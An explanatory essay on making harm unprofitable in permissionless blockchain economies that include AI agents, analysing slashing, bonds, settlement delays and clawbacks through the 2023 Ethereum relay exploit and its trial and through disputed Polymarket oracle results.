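# Making harm unprofitable in open economies of AI agents

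## How a rule can take the profit out of causing harm

An open economy here means a market that anyone, human or software, can join without permission or proof of identity. (In macroeconomics, the phrase means a country that trades with others.) The clearest examples are on public blockchains, where people lend, trade and bet using strings of characters as account names, often without anyone checking who they are. A growing share of the participants are AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own for a person or firm, such as by trading, paying or signing contracts.

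Open economies of AI agents are hard to police because they have few gatekeepers like banks and brokers, which know their customers, can turn them away, and can help a court find them. Designers of these economies rely on incentives instead, writing rules meant to stop anyone from profiting by causing harm. Whether the rules work depends on a fairly simple calculation, which economists worked out for ordinary crime decades before blockchains existed.

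A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in sync without a central owner. Validators propose and confirm each new block of transactions, and each must lock up a stake to do so, typically 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency) on the Ethereum blockchain. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of lending, trading and other financial services that run as smart contracts. Smart contracts cannot access outside information on their own, so services called oracles supply them with facts such as prices. An exploit is the use of a flaw in a program or rule to take money its designers did not mean to give.

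### What AI agents already do there

AI agents mostly make very small payments. The best-documented channel is x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Software requests something from a server, the server returns a price, and the software sends back a signed payment. A developer puts an allowance of stablecoins (tokens pegged to the dollar) in the agent's wallet, and the agent buys what its task needs, such as fresh data, help from a more capable model, or a security check on some code, without a person approving each purchase. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. The running total of x402 payments there was roughly 1,500 in mid-2025 and had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% of the payments were for less than ten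 cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

Agents also hire other agents, paying specialists to do parts of a task. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) lists an emerging Ethereum standard, ERC-8183, that provides escrow for such jobs. ASPERN's tracking site, *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, had counted 413,569 agent-to-agent jobs on Base by late October 2026, and about $1.0 million settled between agents in total. Agents trade as well. The same site lists 2,266 vaults (pooled funds under a smart contract) that are either declared to be software-run or sit on a venue built for software-run vaults, though together they hold under $1 million. It also reports signs of automated trading in 344 undeclared vaults holding $4.49 billion, but the automation may be an ordinary script rather than an AI agent.

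These counts deserve suspicion. A cumulative total can't show a decline, and Adams (2026) reported in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* that volume on x402 had fallen 93% during 2026. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the number of payments doesn't measure adoption, because an interested party can manufacture payments. Hodge (2026) made the most careful attempt to filter the data in *Who's Actually Paying?*, for the analytics firm TRM Labs. Hodge started with 198.9 million x402 settlements across three blockchains, worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each on average. Hodge then removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like payments by agents. Hodge concedes that the test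 may miss agents that repeatedly pay a single service.

The agents' own economy is tiny, but an agent with a ten-dollar allowance can reach the same public smart contracts as everyone else, which hold billions of dollars.

### Why the rules are still open to choice

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, make the fullest case that nobody has yet settled how these markets will work. They classify agent markets by origin and permeability. An intentional market is designed for a purpose, while an emergent one grows as a by-product of people adopting the technology. Permeability is the degree to which money and trouble pass between the market and the human economy. If nothing changes, they expect a vast, emergent and highly permeable market, in which a crash among agents could spread to the human economy.

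They treat this as avoidable. Today's economic infrastructure serves people and companies, so somebody has to adapt it for agents anyway, and the choices they make (how agents identify themselves, who is liable, when a payment becomes final) will determine the incentives. They propose that automated overseers watch the market, automated adjudicators place temporary holds on suspect accounts or transactions, and human experts review the hardest cases.

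Standards for agent payments were still unsettled in 2026. Hodge counts four emerging ones, and the x402 protocol got a foundation only in July, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard and Google. In x402's current design, the agent signs a payment and an intermediary broadcasts it, which, as Hodge points out, leaves no place for a hold or a review queue. Another design could include one, but coordination is an obstacle because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, no single actor controls how permeable the market is. A platform that adds a waiting period on its own may lose its customers to a faster one.

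### Becker's condition

The sum itself comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker set aside theories about criminal character and assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the penalty in money terms, p for the probability of conviction and U for the utility a person gets from money. The expected utility of offending is then

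p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For somebody indifferent to risk, this shrinks to Y − p × f. Compared with doing nothing, the offence does not pay when

p × f > Y,

that is, when the chance of getting caught times the penalty exceeds the gain.

If an offender gains 100 from causing harm and has a one-in-two chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be above 200 for the offender to lose money on average. A penalty of 101 is more than the gain, but the offender pays it only half the time and keeps the 100 either way, which leaves an average profit of 49.50.

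If the chance of getting caught drops to one in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 10,000. The two regimes are equivalent to an offender indifferent to risk. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against such offenders is to catch very few of them and punish those few enormously, because catching people costs money and raising a fine does not. He also noted that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, this is true if offenders like risk, and the state-level crime data he cites are consistent with it.

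An open economy can usually seize only what a participant has deposited, which limits the penalty, f. It therefore cannot keep raising f to make up for weak detection, and has to improve detection or reduce the gain from causing harm.

### The same sum on a blockchain

Blockchain designers use a version of the condition with different names. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, define the cost of corruption as the minimum loss that any adversary must bear to attack a system successfully, and the profit from corruption as the maximum an adversary can extract by doing so. The system counts as safe when

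cost of corruption > profit from corruption.

Becker's probability of punishment still applies here, but it is close to one. These designers are mainly concerned with double-signing, where a validator signs two conflicting versions of the record. The signatures prove the offence, software can check them, and the stake is already locked up where the protocol can take it.

In the type of system that Deb and colleagues analyse, attacking the record requires validators with at least a third of the total stake. In June 2023 Ethereum had about $33 billion at stake, so attackers would have forfeited roughly $11 billion. The assets on Ethereum were worth around $410 billion, but Deb and colleagues argue that this does not make it hopelessly insecure, because an attacker cannot take everything on the chain. The exposed transactions are those that lead somebody to hand over value elsewhere, such as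 a payout from an exchange, and recipients can limit the damage by waiting longer before they act.

Validators need a penalty for attacking, even though a successful attack would wreck the price of the currency they hold. Deb and colleagues show why with an example. Suppose an outsider offers each validator a bribe that pays slightly more than the normal reward if the attack fails, and a small sum if it succeeds. If the attack fails, validators who took the bribe earn more than those who refused. If it succeeds, the currency is worthless for everybody, but those who took the bribe still get the small sum. Each validator is therefore better off taking the bribe, whatever the others do. When they all take it, the attack succeeds and the outsider pays next to nothing. The fall in price deters nobody because it hurts honest and dishonest validators alike, so a penalty has to target the culprits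 specifically.

The cost of an attack is thus fairly easy to calculate, but the profit is not. An attacker might use derivatives to bet that the currency will fall, and collect the winnings somewhere the protocol has no record of. Durvasula and Roughgarden's *Robust Restaking Networks* takes estimates of attack profits as given, and describes producing them in practice as an open problem. It also shows how easily one stake can be counted several times. In one of its examples, three validators with one unit of stake each secure the same four services, and corrupting each service is worth one unit. An attack on all four earns four units and costs the validators their three units of stake.

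Applications are also exposed through the other services they depend on. EigenCloud's white paper *EigenLayer* points out that corrupting an application costs no more than corrupting its weakest dependency. If a lending contract on a well-defended blockchain gets its prices from an oracle with little stake behind it, the contract is only as safe as that oracle. People do take advantage when the profit exceeds the cost. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, one Ethereum validator accepted a penalty of 1 ETH to gain around $20 million.

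### Five tools and the terms they change

Becker's formula assumes that an offender keeps the whole gain even when convicted, but that need not be so. In a slightly more general version that makes rules easier to compare, harm is unprofitable when the chance of getting caught times the penalty exceeds the gain the culprit can expect to keep. A rule can therefore make harm unprofitable by raising the penalty or by reducing that gain.

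Slashing imposes a penalty by automatically destroying or seizing part or all of a participant's stake after proof that the participant broke a rule. The stake is a standing deposit that covers everything the participant does in its role.

A bond also raises the penalty, but it covers only one claim, job or activity, and its owner loses it if that proves false or harmful. For example, an agent that offers to audit a contract might post a bond of 50 and lose it if the audit turns out to be made up. Because each bond covers a single act, its size can depend on what that act puts at risk.

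Delayed settlement is a waiting period before a payment, withdrawal or decision becomes final. It reduces the expected gain from causing harm, because if somebody discovers the harm during the wait and can cancel the transaction, the culprit never gets the money. If that happens three times in four, the expected gain in the example falls from 100 to 25. With a one-in-two chance of punishment, the penalty then has to exceed only 50, rather than 200, to make the harm unprofitable. Honest users also have to wait.

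Clawback means taking back or freezing money after it has been paid out or stolen, which reduces the gain the offender keeps. If clawback recovers 60 of the 100 every time, the penalty only has to exceed 80. But someone must have the power to freeze or take money in other people's accounts, and they could abuse it.

An outcome-exclusion rule prevents a listed harmful outcome from being reached or from paying anyone. This removes the gain, so no penalty is needed and nobody has to catch the culprit. For example, if a betting market offers no contract on a warehouse burning down, nobody can win a bet there by burning it. The rule does not remove profits made elsewhere, such as those of the warehouse's competitors.

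The culprit's gain here is net of its own costs, so anything that makes exploits cheaper to find, including AI, raises the profit from harm even if the rules don't change.

### What the tools take for granted

All five tools assume, to varying degrees, that someone or something can recognise the harm, that the culprit has something to lose that the rule can take, and that the culprit cares about money.

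Double-signing is easy to recognise, but most other kinds of harm are not. Deb and colleagues separate faults that software can prove from faults that only become apparent through slow public discussion, such as validators censoring somebody's transactions. Automatic penalties suit the first kind. For the second, somebody has to judge, and the judge can be wrong or corrupt. Exclusion rules have the same problem, because the people who write them must recognise the harm before it has ever happened.

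Open economies struggle most with making penalties reach the culprit. One participant can secretly run many accounts, known as Sybil identities, and if a new account is free, a ban is a penalty of approximately zero. By late October, ASPERN had read 1.68 million agent registrations in one public registry, and about half of the addresses that had ever paid for anything through the channels it follows had done so only once. That doesn't prove bad faith, since many people try something once. Reputation looks no more reliable than bans, since ten addresses wrote 38% of all the agent ratings ASPERN read, and most rated agents had exactly one rater.

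Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood as a defence. This is a credential showing that a unique human is behind an account, based for example on an iris scan or on vouching by people already verified. They propose it for particular activities, such as handing out a basic income. A market that required it of every participant would no longer be open in the sense used here. Stakes and bonds have the advantage of not requiring participants to prove their identity, because the money is at risk whoever owns it.

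But only that money is at risk. A participant is judgment-proof if it has too little to lose for a penalty to matter. Somebody who has deposited 20 and can steal 100 comes out 80 ahead even if caught every time, and raising the official penalty does not change this. A rich participant with several accounts can also make itself judgment-proof by doing the harm through the one that holds the least. AI agents on small allowances are close to judgment-proof from the start. Penalizing an agent's owner instead requires knowing who the owner is, but Hodge notes that declaring ownership of an agent's address is voluntary, that most participants do not bother, and that nobody verifies the claims. Tomašev and colleagues write that responsibility is also hard to divide between an agent's creator, deployer and user under existing legal frameworks. They suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as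 one accountable body, much as the law treats a company.

A saboteur who does not care about money may attack even at a loss. Deb and colleagues accept this, and would rather use the slashed stake to compensate victims than have the protocol burn it, which leaves them with nothing. Accidents pose a similar problem. Tomašev and colleagues list faults in the underlying model, bad input data and hacking by other agents among the causes of harm, and none of these involves an agent weighing up a profit. A penalty may still make the owner more careful, since Becker's theory requires only that people respond to costs and benefits, not that they calculate them perfectly. An AI agent that forfeits its owner's deposit loses nothing of its own, so whether the prospect of forfeiting it changes the agent's behaviour depends on how its developers trained and instructed it.

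## Slashing: the 2023 theft from Ethereum trading bots

Ethereum has slashed validators since staking began in late 2020. Double-signing is about the easiest offence to punish, yet in April 2023 the operators of one validator did it on purpose, giving up 1 ETH to gain roughly $20 million.

### What counts as an offence, and what it costs

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots. In each slot the protocol picks one validator at random to propose a block and assigns others to vote on it. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, every slashable offence is a form of self-contradiction. A validator contradicts itself by proposing two different blocks for the same slot or by casting conflicting votes. Each vote links an earlier checkpoint in the record to a later one. Two votes conflict if they support different versions of the same later checkpoint, or if the span of one encloses the span of the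 other. Without the rule against enclosing votes, a validator could support two rival histories without ever voting twice for the same checkpoint. The evidence is always a pair of signed messages, so proving an offence doesn't require showing what the validator intended.

Once a block includes the evidence, the protocol takes an initial penalty. In April 2023 this was 1/32 of the stake, or 1 ETH out of the standard 32. The protocol then forces the validator out and holds the rest of the stake for about 36 days. During that period it also charges the validator for missed votes, which at the time came to about 0.08 ETH in normal conditions.

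Halfway through the 36 days there is a further penalty, which grows when many validators offend together:

penalty = min(B, 3 × S × B ÷ T)

Here B is the validator's stake, S is all the stake slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing, and T is the total stake of all validators. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* gives an example in which validators holding 5% of all stake are slashed together and each loses 15% of its stake, or 4.8 ETH out of 32. If validators holding a third of all stake are slashed together, each loses everything. An attack on the record also takes a third of all stake, so the penalty is highest when the offenders could carry one out.

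Sproul, in *Unbundling attacks on MEV relays using RPC*, put the number of validators at about 560,000 in spring 2023. With that many validators, the formula gives a penalty of less than 0.0002 ETH for one that offends alone, which the software of the time rounded down to zero.

### Who gets slashed

The design treats a lone offense by a validator as a probable mistake, and the record supports this. As far as Benjamin Edgington could determine in eth2book, every slashing but one came from an operator running the same keys on two machines, perhaps to stay online if one failed. When both machines are running, they can sign conflicting messages for the same validator. A batch of 39 slashings in September 2025 fits the pattern, since it followed mistakes by staking companies, not an attack. The affected validators used SSV Network, a service that lets several operators run a validator together.

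A large penalty is hard to defend if it falls almost entirely on careless people. Edgington argued for abolishing the initial penalty, which had in practice punished small operators for setting up their machines badly. Ethereum has come close to doing so. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* lists losses of about 0.25 ETH in the first period, then 0.5, then 1 ETH, and about 0.008 ETH since an upgrade in 2025. The specification for that upgrade, Ethereum's *Electra*, sets the initial penalty at 1/4,096 of the stake and allows a single validator to hold up to 2,048 ETH. Badly configuring a validator of that size would have cost its owner 64 ETH at the old rate, compared with half an ETH at the new one.

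The upgrade set the reward for reporting an offence at 1/4,096 of the stake, the same as the initial penalty. The penalty therefore no longer destroys any money overall, because an equal amount goes to the validator that puts the evidence in a block. Figment estimates the fines for missed votes at about 0.05 ETH, so a lone offender's losses are now mostly these fines and missed income.

This leniency benefits both honest operators and anyone who breaks a rule alone and on purpose, as the one exception on Edgington's list did.

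### Who could see what in April 2023

Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is profit from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Most validators leave those choices to specialists, who bid at auction for the right to fill a block. The auctions run on MEV-Boost, software that the development group Flashbots introduced in 2022.

Much of the MEV in this case came from sandwich trades, in which a bot buys just before another person's trade and sells just after it. The bots find their targets in the public queue of waiting transactions, but they send their own trades privately to a builder. The builder assembles a block and passes it to a relay, a trusted go-between. The relay shows the validator only a summary of the block, called a header, and the price on offer. The relay releases the block's contents only after the validator signs the header of the best offer.

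The bots depend on this secrecy because a validator that could read the block before committing to it could take the profitable trades for itself. Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* explains that protecting builders against this is one of the relay's main jobs. A validator could still sign the header, read the contents and then propose a different block. But it would be signing two blocks for one slot, which is slashable, and the relay's version would normally have a head start in reaching the voters.

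According to Flashbots' *Post mortem*, a flaw in the relay software let a validator see a block's contents even when the relay's own attempt to publish that block failed, so the relay lost its head start. Late on 2 April 2023, a validator registered only 17 days earlier used the flaw against the ultra sound relay. The network accepted the validator's replacement block because it had no rival.

The validator's operators had made the block valuable themselves. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they placed eight trades as bait, on terms that tempted sandwich bots to commit very large sums. The bots bought first, expecting to sell within the same block. The replacement block broke up the sandwiches, so the bots made their purchases but not their planned sales. In one example prosecutors showed at trial, a bot swapped $2.3 million in stablecoins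 for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

The victims were trading firms. David Yakira, chief executive of the Israeli firm Savannah Technologies, testified that it lost $14 million overnight (Insurance Journal, 2025). Flashbots put the total loss at about $20 million, and prosecutors put it at about $25 million.

### How large a penalty would have been enough

Sproul estimated in May 2023 that 380 validators would cost around $22.5 million, which works out to about $59,000 per 32 ETH stake, or $1,850 per ETH. At that price, the penalties compare with Flashbots' lower estimate of the gain as follows.

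| Penalty | Amount | In dollars | Share of a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial penalty in April 2023 | 1 ETH | $1,850 | 0.009% |
| The validator's entire stake | 32 ETH | $59,000 | 0.3% |
| Initial penalty since 2025 | 0.008 ETH | $14 | 0.00007% |

Becker's condition fails here even though punishment was almost certain. To make the exploit unprofitable, the protocol would have needed to take about 340 full stakes (some 10,800 ETH), or about 420 by the prosecutors' figure. Very few validators would join a protocol that required each of them to deposit that much. Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, listed higher penalties for double-signing as one possible response, but warned that losing all 32 ETH might not deter anyone when the opportunity is big enough.

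The bait makes it even harder to set the right penalty. If Ethereum's designers had required a stake equal to the MEV a block usually contains, it would have been far too low, because the people who exploited the block had first increased the MEV in it. The joint penalty doesn't help either, because it rises with the number of offenders, regardless of how much harm each of them does.

Sproul's figure of 380 validators comes from a different calculation. Sproul had found another way to attack relays, since blocked, and worked out that an attacker would need about that many validators for an even chance that the right conditions would occur when one of them was proposing a block. Sproul remarked that the cost was dangerously close to what the first exploit had earned. But the $22.5 million is capital, which is easy to confuse with a penalty, and the attacker wouldn't lose it. Only the validators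 that broke a rule would be slashed, and the others could later withdraw their stakes in full. The requirement would therefore keep out attackers who lacked the capital but do little to deter rich ones.

Ethereum burned the 1 ETH it slashed, so the victims received none of it. It would have covered very little of the $20 million those firms had lost.

### The repair, and what it cost honest validators

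The exploit took one slot. According to Flashbots' timeline, the first public notice came nearly seven hours later. The ultra sound team switched off its relay an hour and a half after that, and a patch was ready by 10:06 UTC the next morning.

The fix targeted the attacker's gain and left the penalty unchanged. Relays would now release a block's contents to a validator only after successfully publishing the block. D'Amato and Neuder (2023) concluded in *Equivocation attacks in mev-boost and ePBS* that this made the original exploit infeasible. They also described a more general version, in which a dishonest validator has to win a race against a block already spreading through the network. This version is harder to carry out, but relays at the time could not prevent it.

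On the same day, Flashbots and the ultra sound team found that a validator could have exploited a related weakness by requesting a block very late and missing its own slot. Missing a slot is not a slashable offence, so the only penalty would have been the lost income. Relays responded by refusing requests made more than two seconds into a slot. But honest validators also ask late, because they are far from the relay or are waiting for a better offer, and Flashbots conceded that a relay cannot distinguish them from dishonest ones. Some honest validators began to miss their slots, and about 12 hours later relays started raising the limit to three seconds.

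The extra checks also delayed the publication of blocks. Paradigm describes five main changes that developers made in the days after the exploit, all of which added delay. One was a random pause of up to half a second. Validators vote four seconds into a slot, and if a block reaches too few of them by then, the next proposer may build around it and drop it. In the worst hour, the network dropped 13 blocks, or 4.3%, about five times the normal rate. The honest proposers of those blocks lost the income from them. For some, this could have been a large sum, because MEV is spread unevenly across blocks. Developers withdrew many of the changes once they understood the effect.

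D'Amato and Neuder discussed a more thorough remedy, in which the voting validators commit to a header before the relay releases the contents. This would stop a dishonest proposer from substituting another block after reading the first. But it would add another step to a tight schedule, and they thought it would probably require moving the vote from four seconds to six.

### United States v. Peraire-Bueno

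The protocol had no further penalty to impose, but in May 2024 US prosecutors charged Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at MIT, with wire fraud and with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. Each count carried up to 20 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than losing any deposit a validator could make.

Prosecutors called it theft. In *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the brothers planned for months, set up shell companies, refused requests to return the money and moved it around to hide where it came from. They had also allegedly searched online for exchanges with weak identity checks, extradition procedures and the crimes listed in the indictment. If so, they were worried about being prosecuted, not only about losing 1 ETH.

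The defence described the same events as aggressive but legitimate trading. It said that nobody had forced the bots to take the bait, and that their owners made money by giving ordinary traders worse prices. Coin Center, which lobbies for cryptocurrency users and developers, focused on incentives in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections to "Honest Validator" Theory*. It argued that "honest" validation means following mathematical rules, not behaving decently. In its view, participants already took into account Ethereum's sanction for signing two conflicting blocks, and adding a felony conviction would upset the balance that the designers had chosen. Coin Center also considered a conviction unfair because, only seven months after Ethereum had switched to staking, people could not have known that anyone would treat their conduct as a crime.

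The point about fair notice is serious, but the argument about incentives is weak. If slashing was simply the price of double-signing, the amount suited misconfigured machines, and nobody had chosen it with a $20 million gain in mind. Coin Center also wrote that the community had not debated changing the protocol in response, but within three weeks D'Amato and Neuder had proposed changes to how validators vote, and Paradigm had raised the possibility of higher slashing penalties. As far as Coin Center knew, the community did not seriously consider rewriting the record to return the money, as Ethereum had done after an earlier hack.

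The trial in the autumn of 2025 lasted three weeks. Prosecutors wanted jurors told that they could convict even if the brothers did not know they were breaking the law, which the defence called outrageous. Judge Jessica Clarke told jurors that the brothers had to have had a bad purpose but need not have known that their actions were illegal, according to DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared*. Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November, after three days of deliberation and many notes from the jury. One juror told reporters afterwards that the jury agreed about the facts but struggled with how the law applied to them.

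The defence then asked Clarke to acquit the brothers without another trial, and the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry advocacy group, filed a brief in support. Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026. The decision depended on one element of wire fraud, a material misrepresentation, which roughly means a lie that matters to whoever receives it. The validator had sent the relay a header with false entries in two fields, but the relay never checked those fields, so the entries, in Clarke's words, "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The money-laundering charge also failed, because without a fraud there were no proceeds to launder.

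Clarke accepted that the scheme might have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but did not think this made it fraud. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes the opinion's description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". It also reports that Clarke compared the case to the exploit of the trading platform Mango Markets, a case in which a court had overturned the charges on similar reasoning a year earlier.

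The ruling is narrower than the celebrations suggested. Clarke said the question was not whether the conduct was moral or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked. If the absence of terms of use counted in the brothers' favour, a relay or exchange may be able to protect itself by adopting clear terms, which could give prosecutors a stronger case. It would then have to get anonymous users to agree to them.

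The reasoning about software could matter more. A program that checks a false entry will reject it, and a program that never reads the entry is not relying on it. By this logic, a false statement to a program, such as a false price report, is most likely to count as fraud when the program acts on it but cannot verify it. Exploits that rely on a missing check, as this one did, may be hard to prosecute as wire fraud. Anyone planning one will presumably think conviction less likely than they would have in 2024, although two and a half years under indictment is itself a considerable penalty.

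### What slashing can guarantee

Because the legal penalty is in doubt, it matters more how well slashing works by itself. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) examines when a protocol can make an attack on its record expensive for the attackers without also hurting honest participants, as a fall in the currency's price would. Slashing does this by confiscating the attackers' stake, provided the protocol can act before they withdraw their money.

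The answer depends on the network and on how much of the stake the attackers control.

- If messages always arrive within a known time and the honest validators reliably stay online, a protocol with slashing can make attacks expensive as long as the attackers hold less than two-thirds of the stake.
- If messages always arrive in time but honest participants may go offline without warning, no protocol can do it once the attackers hold half of the resources that secure the system.
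- If the network can delay messages for an unknown length of time, no protocol can do it once the attackers hold a third, even if honest validators stay online.

Delay matters because slashing is a transaction that the network has to agree on. If a disruption lasts long enough, attackers may be able to cash out on one version of the record before honest validators learn that another exists.

These theorems cover attacks that make honest participants accept conflicting records, which the April 2023 exploit did not do. The network confirmed a single block for the slot, every transaction in it was valid, and the attackers needed only one of more than half a million validators. Slashing applied only because the exploit happened to require two signatures for the same slot. A stake large enough to protect the record can do almost nothing to protect a trader whose money depends on what a validator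 sees and when.

### One stake behind several services

Restaking lets a validator pledge the same stake to other services, such as an oracle, if it accepts their slashing rules as well as Ethereum's. A new service can then start without raising its own deposits, and the validator earns extra fees. But attackers can lose a stake only once, however many services they attack, as in Durvasula and Roughgarden's example of three validators and four services.

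The main results in their *Robust Restaking Networks* concern what happens after an accident. Suppose no attack is profitable at first, but a software error then wipes out some of the stake. A service that was barely protected may now be worth attacking. When validators attack it, they lose their own stakes, which leaves less behind the remaining services and may make another attack worthwhile. Durvasula and Roughgarden showed that a buffer limits the damage. If the cost of every possible attack exceeds the profit by a proportion γ, and the accident destroys a share ψ of all stake, the total loss is at most

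(1 + 1/γ) × ψ.

With a buffer of 10%, an accident that destroys 0.1% of the stake can lead to overall losses of at most 1.1%. With a buffer of 1%, the limit is 10.1%, and as the buffer approaches zero, the formula no longer limits the losses. Operator errors cause nearly all of Ethereum's slashings, so an accident of this kind is a plausible trigger.

EigenLayer, the best-known restaking system, responded to the problem of reuse by letting operators dedicate part of their stake to one service, starting in April 2025. No other service on EigenLayer can slash that part, so it is much clearer how much each service could seize after an attack. The change also gives up some of the saving that made restaking attractive, since an operator backing four services this way has to divide the stake between them. Each service still has to estimate how much an attacker could gain, including any gain the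 attacker can create with bait.

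## Bonds: disputed results on the Polymarket prediction market

A bond can scale with the amount a claim puts at risk, but Polymarket usually asks for $750, whether a bet involves a few thousand dollars or a few hundred million.

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on future events by trading shares. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Smart contracts hold the money, and for most bets they get the result from an oracle called UMA.

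### How a claim becomes a result

UMA accepts a claim as true unless somebody objects. According to Polymarket's documentation, the process works like this:

1. A proposer states the result and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the claim by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the result stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. A challenge starts a second round with a new proposal. If somebody challenges that one too, the question goes to people who hold UMA's own token.
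4. The token holders debate for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours. A disputed result can take four to six days in all.

Only staked tokens count in the vote, and at least 65% of them must back the same answer. UMA keeps votes secret for the first 24 hours, and voters reveal them during the next 24. According to UMA's *FAQs*, anyone who misses a vote or votes against the majority loses 0.1% of their stake to those who voted with it. Withdrawing a stake takes a week.

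Most proposed results are never disputed. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes in Polymarket's blockchain records, or about one dispute per hundred proposals. Many disputes are routine. More than half of the challenges studied in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concerned proposals submitted too early.

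The bond gives proposers good reason to avoid such mistakes. Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*, part of a handbook for users, puts the reward for a correct proposal at $2. A proposer who risks $750 to earn $2 has to be right about 99.7% of the time to break even.

Challengers face easier odds. A successful challenger receives half of the proposer's bond, or $375, and an unsuccessful one loses $750, so a challenge is worth making if the chance of winning is above two-thirds. But the voters decide who wins, and they may be wrong, so someone who is certain of the facts but doubts the voters may sensibly decide not to challenge.

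### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, and had traded about $7 million. Liu and colleagues use the case as their main example of a failed settlement. There was no qualifying agreement, but somebody proposed "Yes", somebody else challenged it, and "Yes" became the final result.

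Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the bet's resolution to a large holder of UMA tokens who cast many "Yes" votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users" but did not refund those who lost money.

The usual $750 bond was about 1/9,300 of the money traded. That ratio exaggerates the mismatch, because the same shares can be traded many times, and a false result benefits traders only by raising the value of the shares they hold at the end. But it doesn't take many shares to make $750 irrelevant. Suppose a trader holds 100,000 "Yes" shares, which will be worthless if the market resolves correctly and worth $100,000 if a false "Yes" is accepted. Risking a $750 bond on the false claim is profitable on average if it has more than about a 0.75%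 chance of succeeding. If the chance were one in two, the bond would have to exceed $100,000 to make the attempt unprofitable.

Even a bond of that size would not have helped in the Ukraine market if the same people had voted the same way. Under UMA's rules, a proposer whose false claim wins the vote gets the bond back, and the challenger who correctly disputed it forfeits a deposit.

The result therefore depended on the voters, probably more than one of them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reports that the five largest wallets held 45.6% of UMA's votes and the 13 largest held over 65%. Unless one person owned most of those wallets, a large holder would have needed other voters to reach the threshold.

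The survey suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early on, and gives the Ukraine market as an example. The 0.1% penalty falls on whoever disagrees with the majority, so someone who expects a false "Yes" to win saves money by voting for it. The penalty is also far too small to stop a determined liar. A voter with $1 million staked on a false answer pays $1,000 if that answer loses, and collects a share of the honest minority's penalties if it wins.

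UMA concedes that these penalties are small and relies mainly on the price of its token. It argues that if voters corrupted a result, the token would collapse before they could withdraw their stakes, so they would lose more than they gained. A falling price hurts honest holders as well as dishonest ones, as it does on Ethereum. The deterrent also requires the public to agree that a result was corrupt and to care enough to sell. Liu and colleagues add that the loss does not depend on how much a particular lie would earn, and that it does not compensate the people who lost their bets.

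They also checked whether the stake needed to control UMA's vote was worth more than an attacker could gain. They had usable data on 3,029 markets whose results somebody challenged before June 2026, and took the value of all outstanding bets as the most an attacker could gain. In 24 of these markets, that maximum exceeded the value of the stake. Attackers there could have profited even if they had lost the entire stake, and UMA's rules don't take any stake from a winning majority.

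### Fewer proposers, but the same voters

The main change since then is in who can propose results. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new version of UMA's contract that Polymarket would manage, and token holders approved it that August. According to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, the new contract accepts proposals only from addresses on an approved list. Polymarket's documentation still says that anyone can propose, but Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist* notes that most Polymarket markets now use the restricted contract. Anyone can still challenge a proposed result.

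Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* reports that the 40 addresses on the first list had made 96% of all proposals in the previous three months and had been right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. So outsiders had made only 4% of the proposals but about two-thirds of the mistakes. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% in the first month and disputes by 68%. The fall in wrong proposals is roughly what one would expect from excluding the outsiders.

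The whitelist made the market less open. Polymarket Guide records complaints from experienced proposers who were left off, and one critic said that most of the approved addresses were bots because only bots proposed often enough to qualify. UMA soon expanded the list to 177 addresses. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires an address to have at least five proposals in six months and an accuracy above 95%.

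The approved addresses are anonymous, so the list relies on track records instead of names. A good record works somewhat like a second bond, because its owner loses future income by lying. But at $2 per proposal, an address would have to make 50,000 correct proposals to earn the $100,000 that the trader in the example could make from one false result.

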